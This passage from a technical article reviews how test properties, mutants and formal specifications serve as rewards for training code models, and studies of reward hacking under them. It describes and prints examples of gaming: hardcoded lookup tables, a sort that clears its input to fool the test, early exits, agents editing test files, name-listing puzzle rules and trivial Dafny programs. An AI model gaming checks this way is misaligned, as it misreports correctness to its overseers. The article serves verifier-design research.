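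LeetProof also writes its own specifications. Feng and colleagues judged that 7 of the 188 it wrote for VERINA's tasks still departed from the intended meaning after a language model had reviewed them. Testing caught 2 of the 7, and the remaining 5 (2.6%) were all too strict. Three of these imposed false limits in edge cases, which testing missed because the model's own test examples happened to satisfy those limits. A weak specification can often be detected by trying outputs close to any correct one, but detecting a false one requires an example of the particular case it gets wrong.

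The other two required a particular way of breaking ties that the task didn't ask for. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a preference for specifications with only one right answer, which the third check also assumes. If two routes are equally short, a sound property must accept both, but the check would report that property as too weak. In the blog post, Feng gives the partition step of quicksort as another example, because the order within each part doesn't matter. Feng proposes requiring instead that any two accepted outputs be equivalent in a sense the user defines, which depends on the user defining it correctly.

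### Wrong answers from mutated programs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, get wrong outputs by changing operators in HumanEval's reference solutions. They keep an input and the mutated program's output whenever that output differs from the correct one. This yields ten wrong outputs per problem, or 1,640 in all. HumanEval+ supplies correct outputs, about 756 per problem.

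Six models then wrote specifications for Rocq, another system that checks proofs. Each model received the task description and the reference solution. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepts all the correct answers and could not prove that it accepts any of the wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of the 164 problems (28.05%), and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on 1.22%.

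Many of these failures come from difficult proofs, so the scores don't show that 72% of the best model's specifications were faulty. Yang and colleagues also wrote and reviewed a specification for each of the 164 problems by hand, which took several person-weeks. When they asked the models to prove that these specifications accept all the correct answers, the most successful model managed it for only 50. They therefore treat a missing proof as inconclusive. The test for weakness errs the other way, by letting weak specifications through. A model first judges whether the specification accepts a wrong answer, and if its answer is no, nobody attempts a proof, even when that judgement is mistaken.

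The choice of mutants also limits what the wrong answers can reveal. One HumanEval problem asks for a list in which the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are sorted and the others stay where they are. For `[7, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9, 10]`, the answer is `[2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10]`. The human-written specification has three rules:

- The output is a rearrangement of the input.
- The elements at the other positions don't change.
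- The elements at every third position are in order.

Suppose a model leaves out the rule that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. The specification then accepts the wrong output `[0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0]`. Mutants that sort the wrong positions, or sort in the wrong direction, can't reveal the missing rule, however many are tested, because they still return rearrangements of their input. Any wrong rearrangement must break one of the other two rules, so the weakened specification still rejects it. Changing a single number in the correct output, such as the 2 at the start to a 1, could reveal the missing rule.

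In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues address the same shortage of useful wrong answers by using adversarial implementations to expand the test suites that grade specifications and programs. They argue that existing benchmarks have too few correct and incorrect cases, which makes models look better than they are.

### Mutants that are not wrong

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no sound property can reject them. The quicksort begins by checking `len(items) == 0`, and a mutation tool might change this to `len(items) <= 0`, which is equivalent because a length can't be negative. If a set contains three real faults and this equivalent mutant, even a perfect property scores only 3/4.

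A low score does little harm if someone looks at the surviving mutants. An automatic loop that treats every survivor as a gap in the tests is more dangerous, because to reject an equivalent mutant it would have to add a rule that also rejects the correct program. Tasks with several right answers create the same problem, since a mutant can return a different route from the original that is equally short and therefore also correct.

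No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. SWE-ABS uses a language model to judge whether each mutant is equivalent to the gold patch and whether it affects behaviour relevant to the issue, which introduces the model's errors. Yang and colleagues avoid this judgement by keeping only cases where the outputs differ. Changing outputs directly also avoids it, because the changed output is guaranteed to differ. Neither approach helps if the different output is also correct, which can only be determined from the task description.

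### When nobody has a correct program

The most serious objection to mutation testing here is that it is circular. Mutants are faulty copies of a program believed to be correct, but new code needs tests because nobody knows whether it is correct.

Mutating the new program can reward the wrong properties. The faulty quicksort keeps the larger elements with the condition `n > pivot`. One of the simplest mutations changes this to `n >= pivot`, which repairs the bug. The false property that the output must be as long as the set of distinct input values holds for the faulty original and fails for the repaired version, so it earns credit for detecting a mutant. The true property that sorting keeps every element fails on the original, so a system that assumes the original is correct would discard it as a false alarm.

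This problem doesn't arise in SWE-ABS or the study by Yang and colleagues, because their benchmarks come with reference solutions. This makes both less useful for new tasks. If a trusted solution exists and the task has a single right answer, a test can compare outputs with that solution's output. When there is a trusted solution, mutants are therefore mainly useful for judging how well a model writes properties, or for tasks where several outputs are acceptable.

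Changing outputs avoids this circularity because it needs only a few correct input-output pairs. Feng suggests that a model can draft these and a person can check them. This takes some human time, and the test is narrower because it covers only the inputs in those pairs. If all the pairs have short lists, a property that is too loose only for long lists will pass. If nobody reviews the model's pairs, they may repeat the misreading that produced the property.

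A validator can also work without a correct program if each of its wrong programs fails on at least one trusted input-output pair. The program that returns zeros gives `[0, 0, 0]` for `[3, 1, 2]`, which doesn't match the confirmed answer, so a property that accepts that output is definitely too weak. The same pair can't show that the quicksort that drops duplicates is wrong, because that program handles `[3, 1, 2]` correctly. Someone has to supply a pair whose input has a repeated element. Subtly wrong programs are the most useful for strengthening a property, but they are also the hardest to prove wrong from a handful of examples.

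Metamorphic relations need more care because they compare several outputs. For example, one relation requires the distance between two towns to be the same in both directions. Changing only one of the two distances always breaks this relation, so it appears to detect every error, but it misses any error that changes both distances in the same way. To measure such a relation, a tester therefore has to change the outputs together or write a complete incorrect program. A program that answers 0 for every pair of towns satisfies this relation and can be written without knowing how to find the shortest route.

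## Can a policy game properties it did not write?

Suppose someone writes the properties before training and keeps them fixed, so the policy learns only to write programs. The policy can't weaken the properties, but it still earns the reward for any program that passes, including a wrong one. How reliably the properties catch wrong programs depends on how hard it is to write one that passes.

### The cheapest program that passes

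Take a sorting task whose reward comes from five examples that the policy knows. This program earns the full reward:

```python
ANSWERS = {
    (): [],
    (7,): [7],
    (2, 1): [1, 2],
    (3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
    (3, 1, 3, 2): [1, 2, 3, 3],
}

def sort_list(items):
    return ANSWERS.get(tuple(items), [])
```

The policy can copy the examples from the task description if they appear there, or from the test file if the agent has access to it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment from LiveCodeBench problems in which agents could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking there.

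The lookup table will almost certainly fail on fresh random inputs. If the table covers a share $c$ of the lists that a generator draws, the program answers all 100 draws correctly with probability $c^{100}$. Even at 90% coverage, this probability is about 1 in 38,000, and a table with five rows would cover far less.

But random inputs alone don't force the policy to sort, because the property may accept something easier.

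| Check | Cheapest program that passes |
|---|---|
| Five known examples | Five-row lookup table |
| Output is ordered, on fresh random lists | Returns an empty list |
| Both of these | Lookup table that returns an empty list for anything else |
| Output is ordered and a permutation of the input, on fresh random lists | Sorts the list |

The program above already passes the combined check in the third row, so adding a weak property to known examples gains almost nothing here. The policy can use one trick for the examples and another for the random lists. The permutation rule leaves nothing to exploit on the tested lists. Properties remove the reward for memorised answers, so any exploit has to come from the acceptance set instead.

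Even a strong rule can fail if the test implements it carelessly. The Hypothesis test for sorting near the start of this article checks both order and permutation, yet this program passes it on every list:

```python
def quicksort(items):
    items.clear()
    return []
```

The program empties the input list before the test compares it with the output, so the test compares two empty lists. This is the state anchoring Canedo describes, but here a policy could earn reward by causing it. Passing the program a copy, with `quicksort(list(items))`, fixes the test.

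Properties also can't stop a program from exploiting the code that runs the tests. If the training system treats a normal exit as a pass, a program can pass by exiting normally before any assertion runs. This works equally well against example-based and property-based tests, so the system has to run the program separately from the code that judges it.

### Fixed or fresh inputs

A training system can fix a property-based test's random seed, the number that determines the draws, so that every program runs on the same 100 lists. This makes rewards repeatable, but it also gives the policy a fixed list of inputs that it could learn, for example by running the generator with that seed or collecting the counterexamples it receives as feedback. A table of answers for these inputs would still be harder to build than the one above, because a property-based test doesn't contain the right answers to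 copy.

A fixed seed can also hide bugs that are not attempts to game the test. By the sampling formula, a program with a bug that one random list in 100 exposes has a 37% chance of passing a run of 100 draws. If the seed is fixed, the result never changes, so for 37% of seeds the faulty program always gets the same reward as a correct one, and training does not favor the correct program. With fresh draws, the faulty program's reward averages 0.37 on every task, compared with 1 for the correct program. A reasonable compromise is to draw new inputs for each training update but run all the competing programs on the same inputs, so that none gets an easier test.

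Drawing new test inputs for each run makes the reward noisy, because the same faulty program can pass one run and fail the next. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such reward errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. They could check every answer exactly, which let them introduce errors into the reward and still measure each model's true accuracy. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy.

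Consistently rejecting some correct answers also mainly caused a delay, if the model could learn to avoid what triggered the rejection. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But an unsound property may reject every correct program for a task, and then the policy can earn reward on that task only by writing a wrong one.

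The random errors in that experiment gave every wrong answer the same chance of passing, but with fresh test inputs the chance depends on the bug. If one list in 1,000 exposes a bug, the faulty code passes a run of 100 lists about 90% of the time, so the reward hardly discourages the bug.

### Training with a metamorphic check

Evidence that a metamorphic check can prevent reward hacking during training comes from logic puzzles rather than code. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used SLR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must find a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

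The usual way to check such a rule is extensional verification, which tests only whether the rule gives the stated direction for each train in the puzzle. A model can pass without finding a pattern by writing a lookup table in logic, stating that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

Isomorphic verification takes the rule that the model wrote for the original puzzle and applies it to a renamed copy. Every train and car gets a new name, while colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same. A real rule still works:

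| Submitted rule | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| `train0` goes east | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has the car `car0` | Passes | Fails |

The third rule looks general but depends on the name of one car. GPT-5 wrote a longer version that lists individual cars in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues compare the two verdicts using a method they call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one.

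This is a metamorphic check in which the submitted rule is the program under test. The original puzzle is the source input, the renamed puzzle is the follow-up, and the relation is that renaming must not change any train's direction. Unlike most metamorphic tests, this one also has the correct answers for the source input, so the answers to the renamed puzzle are known without anyone having to solve it.

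The researchers compared models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards from automatic checks) with models trained without it. They had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models. The table shows how many shortcuts the first group took.

| Model | All 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 |
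| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 |

The eight models in the other group, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but the table also includes models trained this way that took none. Comparing OLMo-3.1 with OLMo-3 32B is more useful because the two had the same training setup, except that OLMo-3.1 had more reinforcement learning. OLMo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 32B took none.

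Models seem to fall back on shortcuts when they can't solve a puzzle. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule for 3% and took a shortcut on 74%. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini solved more puzzles but also took more shortcuts.

To test whether the reward itself could cause the behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier that determined the reward. In the run with extensional verification, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the run with isomorphic verification, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

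This is good evidence that the extensional reward taught the model to list names and that the metamorphic check removed the incentive. But it comes from only one run of each kind, and the gap detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list complete descriptions of the trains, in a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or if it has three green cars." Such a list would still work after the trains are renamed because their attributes don't change. New trains could expose it, just as fresh inputs expose a lookup table.

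People also designed this relation, and they knew that the names carried no information about the directions. Relations that a model proposes for a programming task can be false or too weak, as earlier sections showed. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single kind of puzzle and that training may work differently in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### When the reward accepts wrong answers

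A weak property accepts the same wrong programs every time, so training can reinforce them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes a policy worse. Let $p$ be the probability that a program passes and $q$ the share of passing programs that are wrong. The reward depends only on $p$, but the probability of a correct program is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, the reward improves and the share of correct programs falls from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls while

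$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards wrong programs outweighs the gain from passing more often.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record of programs, rewards and parameter updates can't reveal this problem by itself, because it would look the same if every accepted program were correct. A reader can see that the program that returns an empty list doesn't sort, but only by using knowledge of the task that the reward doesn't contain. Detecting accepted errors therefore requires outside information, such as an audit of some passing programs. The proofs assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

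The arithmetic experiments show how much the form of the verifier's error matters. In one, Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer within a fixed relative error of the true one, much like a property with too wide a tolerance. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers fell within the tolerance. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy plateaued well below the level reached with an exact verifier.

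They then cut the accepted interval in half, keeping only the part above the true answer or only the part below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. The researchers suggest that it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. A verifier that accepts fewer answers is therefore not always safer in training. Many metamorphic relations are inequalities, which may carry the same risk. For example, the rule that a shortest route can't be longer than the direct road puts no limit on underestimates.

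Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly continued to reason correctly and added the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code and invented its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Using an exact verifier on one training step in ten largely repaired the runs whose accuracy had levelled off, but preventing the fall to almost zero required one on every second step. Occasional comparison with trusted answers may therefore be enough to correct a mildly misleading property but not a badly misleading one.

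### Weak test suites for code

Those researchers introduced the errors themselves, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used benchmark. Zhang preregistered the study, recording the main analysis before collecting the data. The study compared two rewards on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One came from the original example-based tests, about three per task, and the other came only from the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder five times with each reward, for 400 steps each time.

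Zhang decided in advance to accept the weak tests if training on them lowered scores by less than 1.5 percentage points on tasks outside the training set. On 292 such tasks, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the weak tests did 0.20 points worse. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, so any loss was probably small. Both groups improved on the original model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+.

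The weak tests did reward wrong programs. Models trained on them earned 8.37 points more training reward than the other models without a corresponding gain in ability. About 9% of the programs they wrote, and 15% of those that earned a reward, passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.57% to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for reasons such as mistakes in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

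The errors seem to have done little damage because their share of the rewarded programs was about the same at the end of training as at the start. In runs of 800 steps with two other small models, Zhang again detected no increase, although one of the two comparisons had too little data to rule it out. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. When a correct program and an incorrect one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. But in about 12% of the groups with a passing program, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only incorrect programs.

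A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would have errors. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded in training that failed the extra tests. On the 77 tasks flagged by the check, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

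These results may not carry over to weak properties. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were mostly genuine attempts that contained a mistake, and a scan found no sign of deliberate tricks. An ordinary attempt at sorting rarely returns an empty list for every input, so a small model might never try this and be rewarded for it. By the study's figures, each run produced about 6,400 programs, or 26 per task, so a trick that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts could easily fail to appear. A larger model that can read the property and work out which wrong programs it would accept might find the trick much sooner.

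### Errors that work on many tasks

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a much larger effect under artificial conditions. They trained a tiny model, with 101,706 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Each answer is one of 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99", so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer throughout training. Their verifier accepted the correct answer to each problem and some wrong answers they had chosen.

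The main experiment varied how many of the 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors constant. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem also changes its answers to the others. A wrong answer that only one problem accepts is penalised on the other 63, while one that all 64 accept is never penalised.

Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but the share ended at 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. The 16% is an average over ten runs and depends heavily on one bad run; the median was 11%. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, which supports the explanation that shared parameters cause it.

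Li and colleagues then compared two ways of repairing a verifier that accepted two wrong answers for each of 64 problems, one common to all the problems and one specific to each. One repair removed the common answer and the other removed the specific ones, so each fixed one error per problem. At the learning rate that their selection rule picked, true accuracy was 98.7% after removing the common answer and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At three times that learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38, with a standard error of 9. The reward was at least 97.3% of its maximum in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

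The 38-point gap thus comes from a setting that the researchers' own rule would not have chosen. A control without shared parameters had a 6-point gap, which accounts for most of the 8-point gap at the lower learning rate but little of the 38-point gap at the higher one.

Zhang's small loss and this large gap don't directly contradict each other. Zhang compared weak tests with stronger ones, whereas Li and colleagues compared two partial repairs, and their model learned far more during training. In their main experiment, the model's accuracy rose from 44% to 97% when the errors were specific to single problems. Zhang's models gained only two or three points, so there was less room for the reward to change their behaviour.

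Li and colleagues suggest another reason: the errors in MBPP's tests are specific to individual tasks, so a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task is usually no use on the next. This also fits the other studies, where the same trick worked across problems. Listing the trains' names works on every puzzle, and saying "python" worked on every sum. But this remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely the errors in Zhang's study are shared across tasks. In the toy model, errors specific to one problem became rarer during training, while the share of errors in Zhang's study mostly held steady.

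If the hypothesis is right, weak properties could be riskier than missing examples, because the same trick, such as returning an empty list or the unchanged input, often satisfies them on many tasks. Running a few such programs against every task's properties before training would take little effort, and the first properties to repair would be those that let the same program pass on many tasks. Zhang's check can't replace this, because it finds only errors that the untrained model already makes.

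## What happens when a policy writes its own properties?

A policy has to find a program that satisfies the properties it is given, but if it also writes the properties, it can change them to fit its program. Letting the policy write them is tempting because people don't have to supply any tests. The policy reads a task, writes a program and some tests, and gets a reward if the program passes.

Every training run in this section uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a policy writes a correct sorting program in 40% of its attempts. In a group of eight, four attempts include a complete property and four include one that accepts everything. The first four score 0.4 on average and the other four score 1, so the group's average is about 0.7. The update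 makes the useless property more likely, even when the program submitted with it is wrong. Once all eight attempts include such a property, they all score 1, and correct programs no longer score higher than wrong ones.

A policy can also learn to write weak example-based tests, even without any intent to cheat. GPT-4.1-mini predicted only 46% of the outputs correctly on LiveCodeBench, so a test based on one of its predictions would have failed a correct program more than half the time. A policy earns more reward by testing inputs whose outputs are easy to predict, and those are often the least likely to expose a bug. This pressure should be weaker for properties if models get them right more often, because the policy would then lose less reward by writing properties that could expose bugs.

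### How each style bends

The quicksort that drops duplicates shows what a policy can adjust. Each change in the table lets the faulty program pass.

| Part of the test | Example-based | Property-based |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result or rule | Expect `[1, 2, 3]` from `[3, 1, 3, 2]` | Require only that the output is in order |
| Inputs | Use a list without repeats | Generate only lists without repeats |
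| Precondition | None to adjust | Discard lists with repeats |
| Tolerance | None for an exact output | Let the length differ by up to ten |
| Amount of testing | Leave out the awkward example | Draw one short list instead of 100 |

Of these changes, only the wrong expected output makes the test false. A trusted sorting program would expose that test by failing it, but would pass all the others. Properties have more parts to adjust, and a policy can make a property useless without making it false.

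A correct example rules out at least some wrong programs, while a property can be too weak to rule out any. The test that sorting `[2, 1]` gives `[1, 2]` is easy, but it still rejects a program that always returns an empty list. A property that requires only that the output be in order accepts that program on every input.

A property is harder to fit to one bug than an example test is. Suppose a sorting function leaves lists of exactly seven elements unsorted. To protect the bug with an example, the policy can run the program on such a list and paste in the output as the expected result, without identifying the fault. The pasted list looks like any other list of numbers. A property-based test with the full sorting rule will probably draw some seven-element lists, so to make it pass, the policy has to weaken the rule for every list or add an exception such as `assume(len(items) != 7)`. The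 exception works only if the policy has identified the bug, and a reader would wonder why it is there.

A short rule is also easier to read than a page of expected outputs, so people can at least check it for both kinds of weakening. It is uncertain how much this helps, because the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised false assertions no better than chance. However, they were judging whether assertions were true, which is a different task from noticing that a true rule leaves something out.

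No published training run appears to have compared self-written properties with self-written examples under this reward. The closest evidence comes from models that write tests without being trained to pass them, from training on self-written examples, and from formal specifications.

### Empty tests without a reward for passing

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, write tests and programs for three Python benchmarks. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote a test suite and then a program, and the next round's prompt included a summary of how the program did on the tests. The experiment did not update the model's parameters, so it shows how often a model writes empty tests before any training on the results.

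The policy rarely wrote empty tests. Of 261,566 tests, 166 (0.06%) contained a bare `assert True`, and another 18,828 (7.2%) had no assertion, so they could fail only if something crashed. The average test failed 37% of the programs. But these counts leave out tests with very weak assertions, such as one that the result is not `None`, so the share of tests that check almost nothing could be higher.

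Menet and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was adapting its tests to its programs over the ten rounds, for example by deleting difficult tests. They measured the length of the test suites and their precision, normally defined as the share of accepted programs that are correct.

| Benchmark | Tests per suite, round 1 | Round 10 | Precision, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
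| BigCodeBenchHard | 9.9 | 10.7 | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 7.2 | 7.8 | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 11.6 | 11.5 | 74.1% | 78.6% |

Neither measure changed much. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, erred in the opposite direction: their programs passed their own tests less often than the benchmark's. Untrained models seem to write too many wrong tests rather than too many empty ones. Rewarding models for passing their own tests would favour removing the wrong ones, and the easiest way to do that is to write tests that can't fail.

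The experiment also shows that a model can write its tests honestly and still not benefit from them. Running them doesn't clarify an ambiguous task description. On LeetCodeDataset, where the descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs, feedback from Qwen3-235B's own tests raised the share of tasks it solved from 25% to 72%. On BigCodeBenchHard, where they don't, the share stayed at about 33%, although feedback from the benchmark's tests raised it to 64%.

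### Rewarding a test for what it reveals

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, trained a single policy to write both programs and tests. They describe a failure called permissiveness collapse, which can occur if the reward for a test increases with the number of programs that pass it. A test that every program passes then earns the maximum reward, and because such tests are easy to write, the policy drifts towards them. Their system, CoVer, instead rewards a test for how much its verdicts reveal about which programs are correct.

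Suppose the policy has written eight programs, four correct and four wrong. Let $E$ be a test's verdict on a program picked at random and $Y$ whether that program is correct. The mutual information between them is

$$I(E;Y) = \sum_{e,\,y} P(e,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(e,y)}{P(e)\,P(y)}.$$

If every program passes, the verdict is independent of whether the program is correct, so $P(e,y) = P(e)P(y)$, every logarithm is zero, and the test carries 0 bits. If exactly the four correct programs pass, the sum has two nonzero terms, each equal to $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \tfrac12$, and the test carries 1 bit.

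A test that passes exactly the four wrong programs also provides 1 bit of information, because anyone who knew it was backwards could reverse its verdicts. The false example that expects `[1, 2, 3]` from `[3, 1, 3, 2]` is such a test if all four wrong programs drop duplicates. Under CoVer, a test therefore gets credit for its information only if better programs tend to pass it, meaning that the covariance between its verdicts and correctness is positive.

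| Programs that pass the test | Information | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0 bits | 0 |
| The four correct ones | 1 bit | 1 |
| The four wrong ones | 1 bit | 0 |
| The four correct ones and two wrong ones | 0.31 bits | 0.31 |
| Three of the correct ones | 0.55 bits | 0.55 |

The last two rows show a weakness in this training method, which can reward a policy for writing an unsound test as long as the test rejects only a few correct programs. The second-to-last test is sound but misses half of the wrong programs. The last test rejects a correct program, yet it earns a higher reward because its verdicts are more informative overall.

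CoVer scores each program by the share of trusted tests it passes, rather than labeling it correct or wrong. Early in training, almost no program passes every trusted test, so under such labels all of them would count as wrong and no test could earn a reward. When Nunez and Najafirad replaced the scores with correct-or-wrong labels, the trained model solved 34.8% of problems on average across five benchmarks, down from 35.9%.

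The scores create another loophole when the policy compares only a few programs. Suppose there are seven trusted tests and eight programs, each passing a different number of them, from 0 to 7. A test that accepts the four best programs carries 1 bit of information about the scores. So does a test that accepts the programs with scores 1, 3, 4 and 7, because no two programs share a score, so knowing the score is enough to determine the verdict. This second test's covariance with the scores is slightly positive, so it earns the full reward despite being almost useless. Nunez and Najafirad write that their estimate needs no correction for small samples, but this example suggests that it does. CoVer compares 16 programs at a time.

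### What CoVer's own tests don't decide

CoVer rewards a program for the share of trusted tests it passes and gives no reward for passing the policy's own tests, so the policy can't raise a wrong program's reward by writing an easy test. This is probably the most important protection in the design, but it is also the main limitation, because every training task needs at least one trusted test. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without trusted tests to future work and say such a version would have to deal with permissiveness collapse and mistakes shared between the two roles.

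Their results show how much each part contributes for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Training | Average solved |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| Writes programs only | 33.5% |
| Also writes tests, each rewarded if all correct programs pass it | 33.9% |
| Also writes tests, rewarded for information | 35.9% |

More than half of the gain came from training on the trusted tests alone. An empty test can earn the full reward in the third row, yet the programs were no worse than with no test-writing. The 0.4-point difference is smaller than the 0.6-point gap between two complete runs of CoVer. Because trusted tests graded the programs in every row, the comparison can't show what collapse would do to a policy whose programs depend on its own tests.

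CoVer's tests are pairs of inputs and outputs, but its information reward uses only passes and failures, so it would work for properties too. Its filter for redundant tests would suit properties less well. The filter cuts 32 candidate tests per task to 16 by dropping those that repeat an input or give the same verdicts as another test, which raised the average by 1.7 points. But suppose one property checks that a sorted list has the right length and another checks that it is a rearrangement of the input. If none of the 16 programs returns the right number of values with some of them wrong, the filter would treat the two properties as duplicates and might keep only the length check, which is weaker.

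### Coverage as a reward

Rewarding tests for coverage would be simpler, but *Ockhamareto* gives coverage no weight because doing so would encourage assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code but check little about what it does. This assertion fails if the function returns nothing, but it accepts almost any other result and could earn almost the full coverage reward.

The reward for a test suite is instead

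$$q = 0.2\,c + 0.8\,m,$$

where $c$ is the share of its tests that pass on a reference implementation and $m$ is its mutation score. A suite of `is not None` assertions that rejects no mutants earns 0.2. One whose tests all pass on the reference and reject half of the mutants earns 0.6.

This reward, combined with a bonus for short suites and separate credit for each test, raised the mutation score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 14.5% to 49.9% on functions it had not trained on. The share of tests that passed on the reference implementation also rose, from 27.6% to 68.8%. About three in ten tests still failed on a correct program, which would make the suites unreliable as an all-or-nothing reward for code. The low weight on $c$ may contribute to these failures, though the paper doesn't isolate its effect.

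The policy also reads the reference implementation before writing its tests. If a new task replaced the reference implementation with the policy's own program, the policy would learn to write tests that the program passes despite its bugs.

### Specification hacking

Formal specifications are similar to properties, and they show what a policy does when a rule is too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. A program received a reward of 1 if the verifier proved it correct, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise.

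On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Allowing for the 0.1 awards, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed the verifier. But when Tan read some of them, many were only a line or two long. One task was a packing problem whose specification required only that the result not be negative. With clearer names, the policy's solution reads:

```dafny
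method pack(bells: int, boxes: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidInput(bells, boxes, sizes)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the rule the result must satisfy. The proof holds for every input, so more testing would not have exposed the program. Tan calls this specification hacking.

The thesis uses the same term for a second pattern, in which the specification already contains the answer. In a task about the remaining area of a farm, a helper function computed $ab - a - b + 1$, and the specification required the result to equal the helper's output. The policy wrote code that just called the helper. This defeats the purpose of the exercise, but unlike the packing program, the code returns the right answer if the helper is right.

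The examples come from five tasks whose outputs Tan logged during training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from hacking. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks and kept 1,149 of 2,334, removing those with unfaithful, leaky or trivial specifications. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247. The new tasks were also harder and came from more sources, so the fall from 0.581 doesn't show how much hacking had contributed either.

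The weak specifications came with the dataset. The training system compared each program's `requires` and `ensures` lines with the originals and gave no reward if they differed. It also rejected commands that switch off verification. Without that comparison, a policy could have received reward on any task with a numeric answer by writing `ensures result >= 0` and returning 0.

### Rewarding specifications for rejecting wrong outputs

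Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, do let the policy write the specification, but for a program it can't change. The verifier alone can't judge the result, since every program satisfies `ensures true`. SpecRL therefore adds a reward for ruling out wrong outputs, which it prepares before training:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the program.
2. The system runs the program and records its outputs.
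3. A language model replaces each output with wrong ones that a loose specification might accept.
4. If the existing specification rejects most of them, a language model looks for gaps they missed, and the system builds a harder set.

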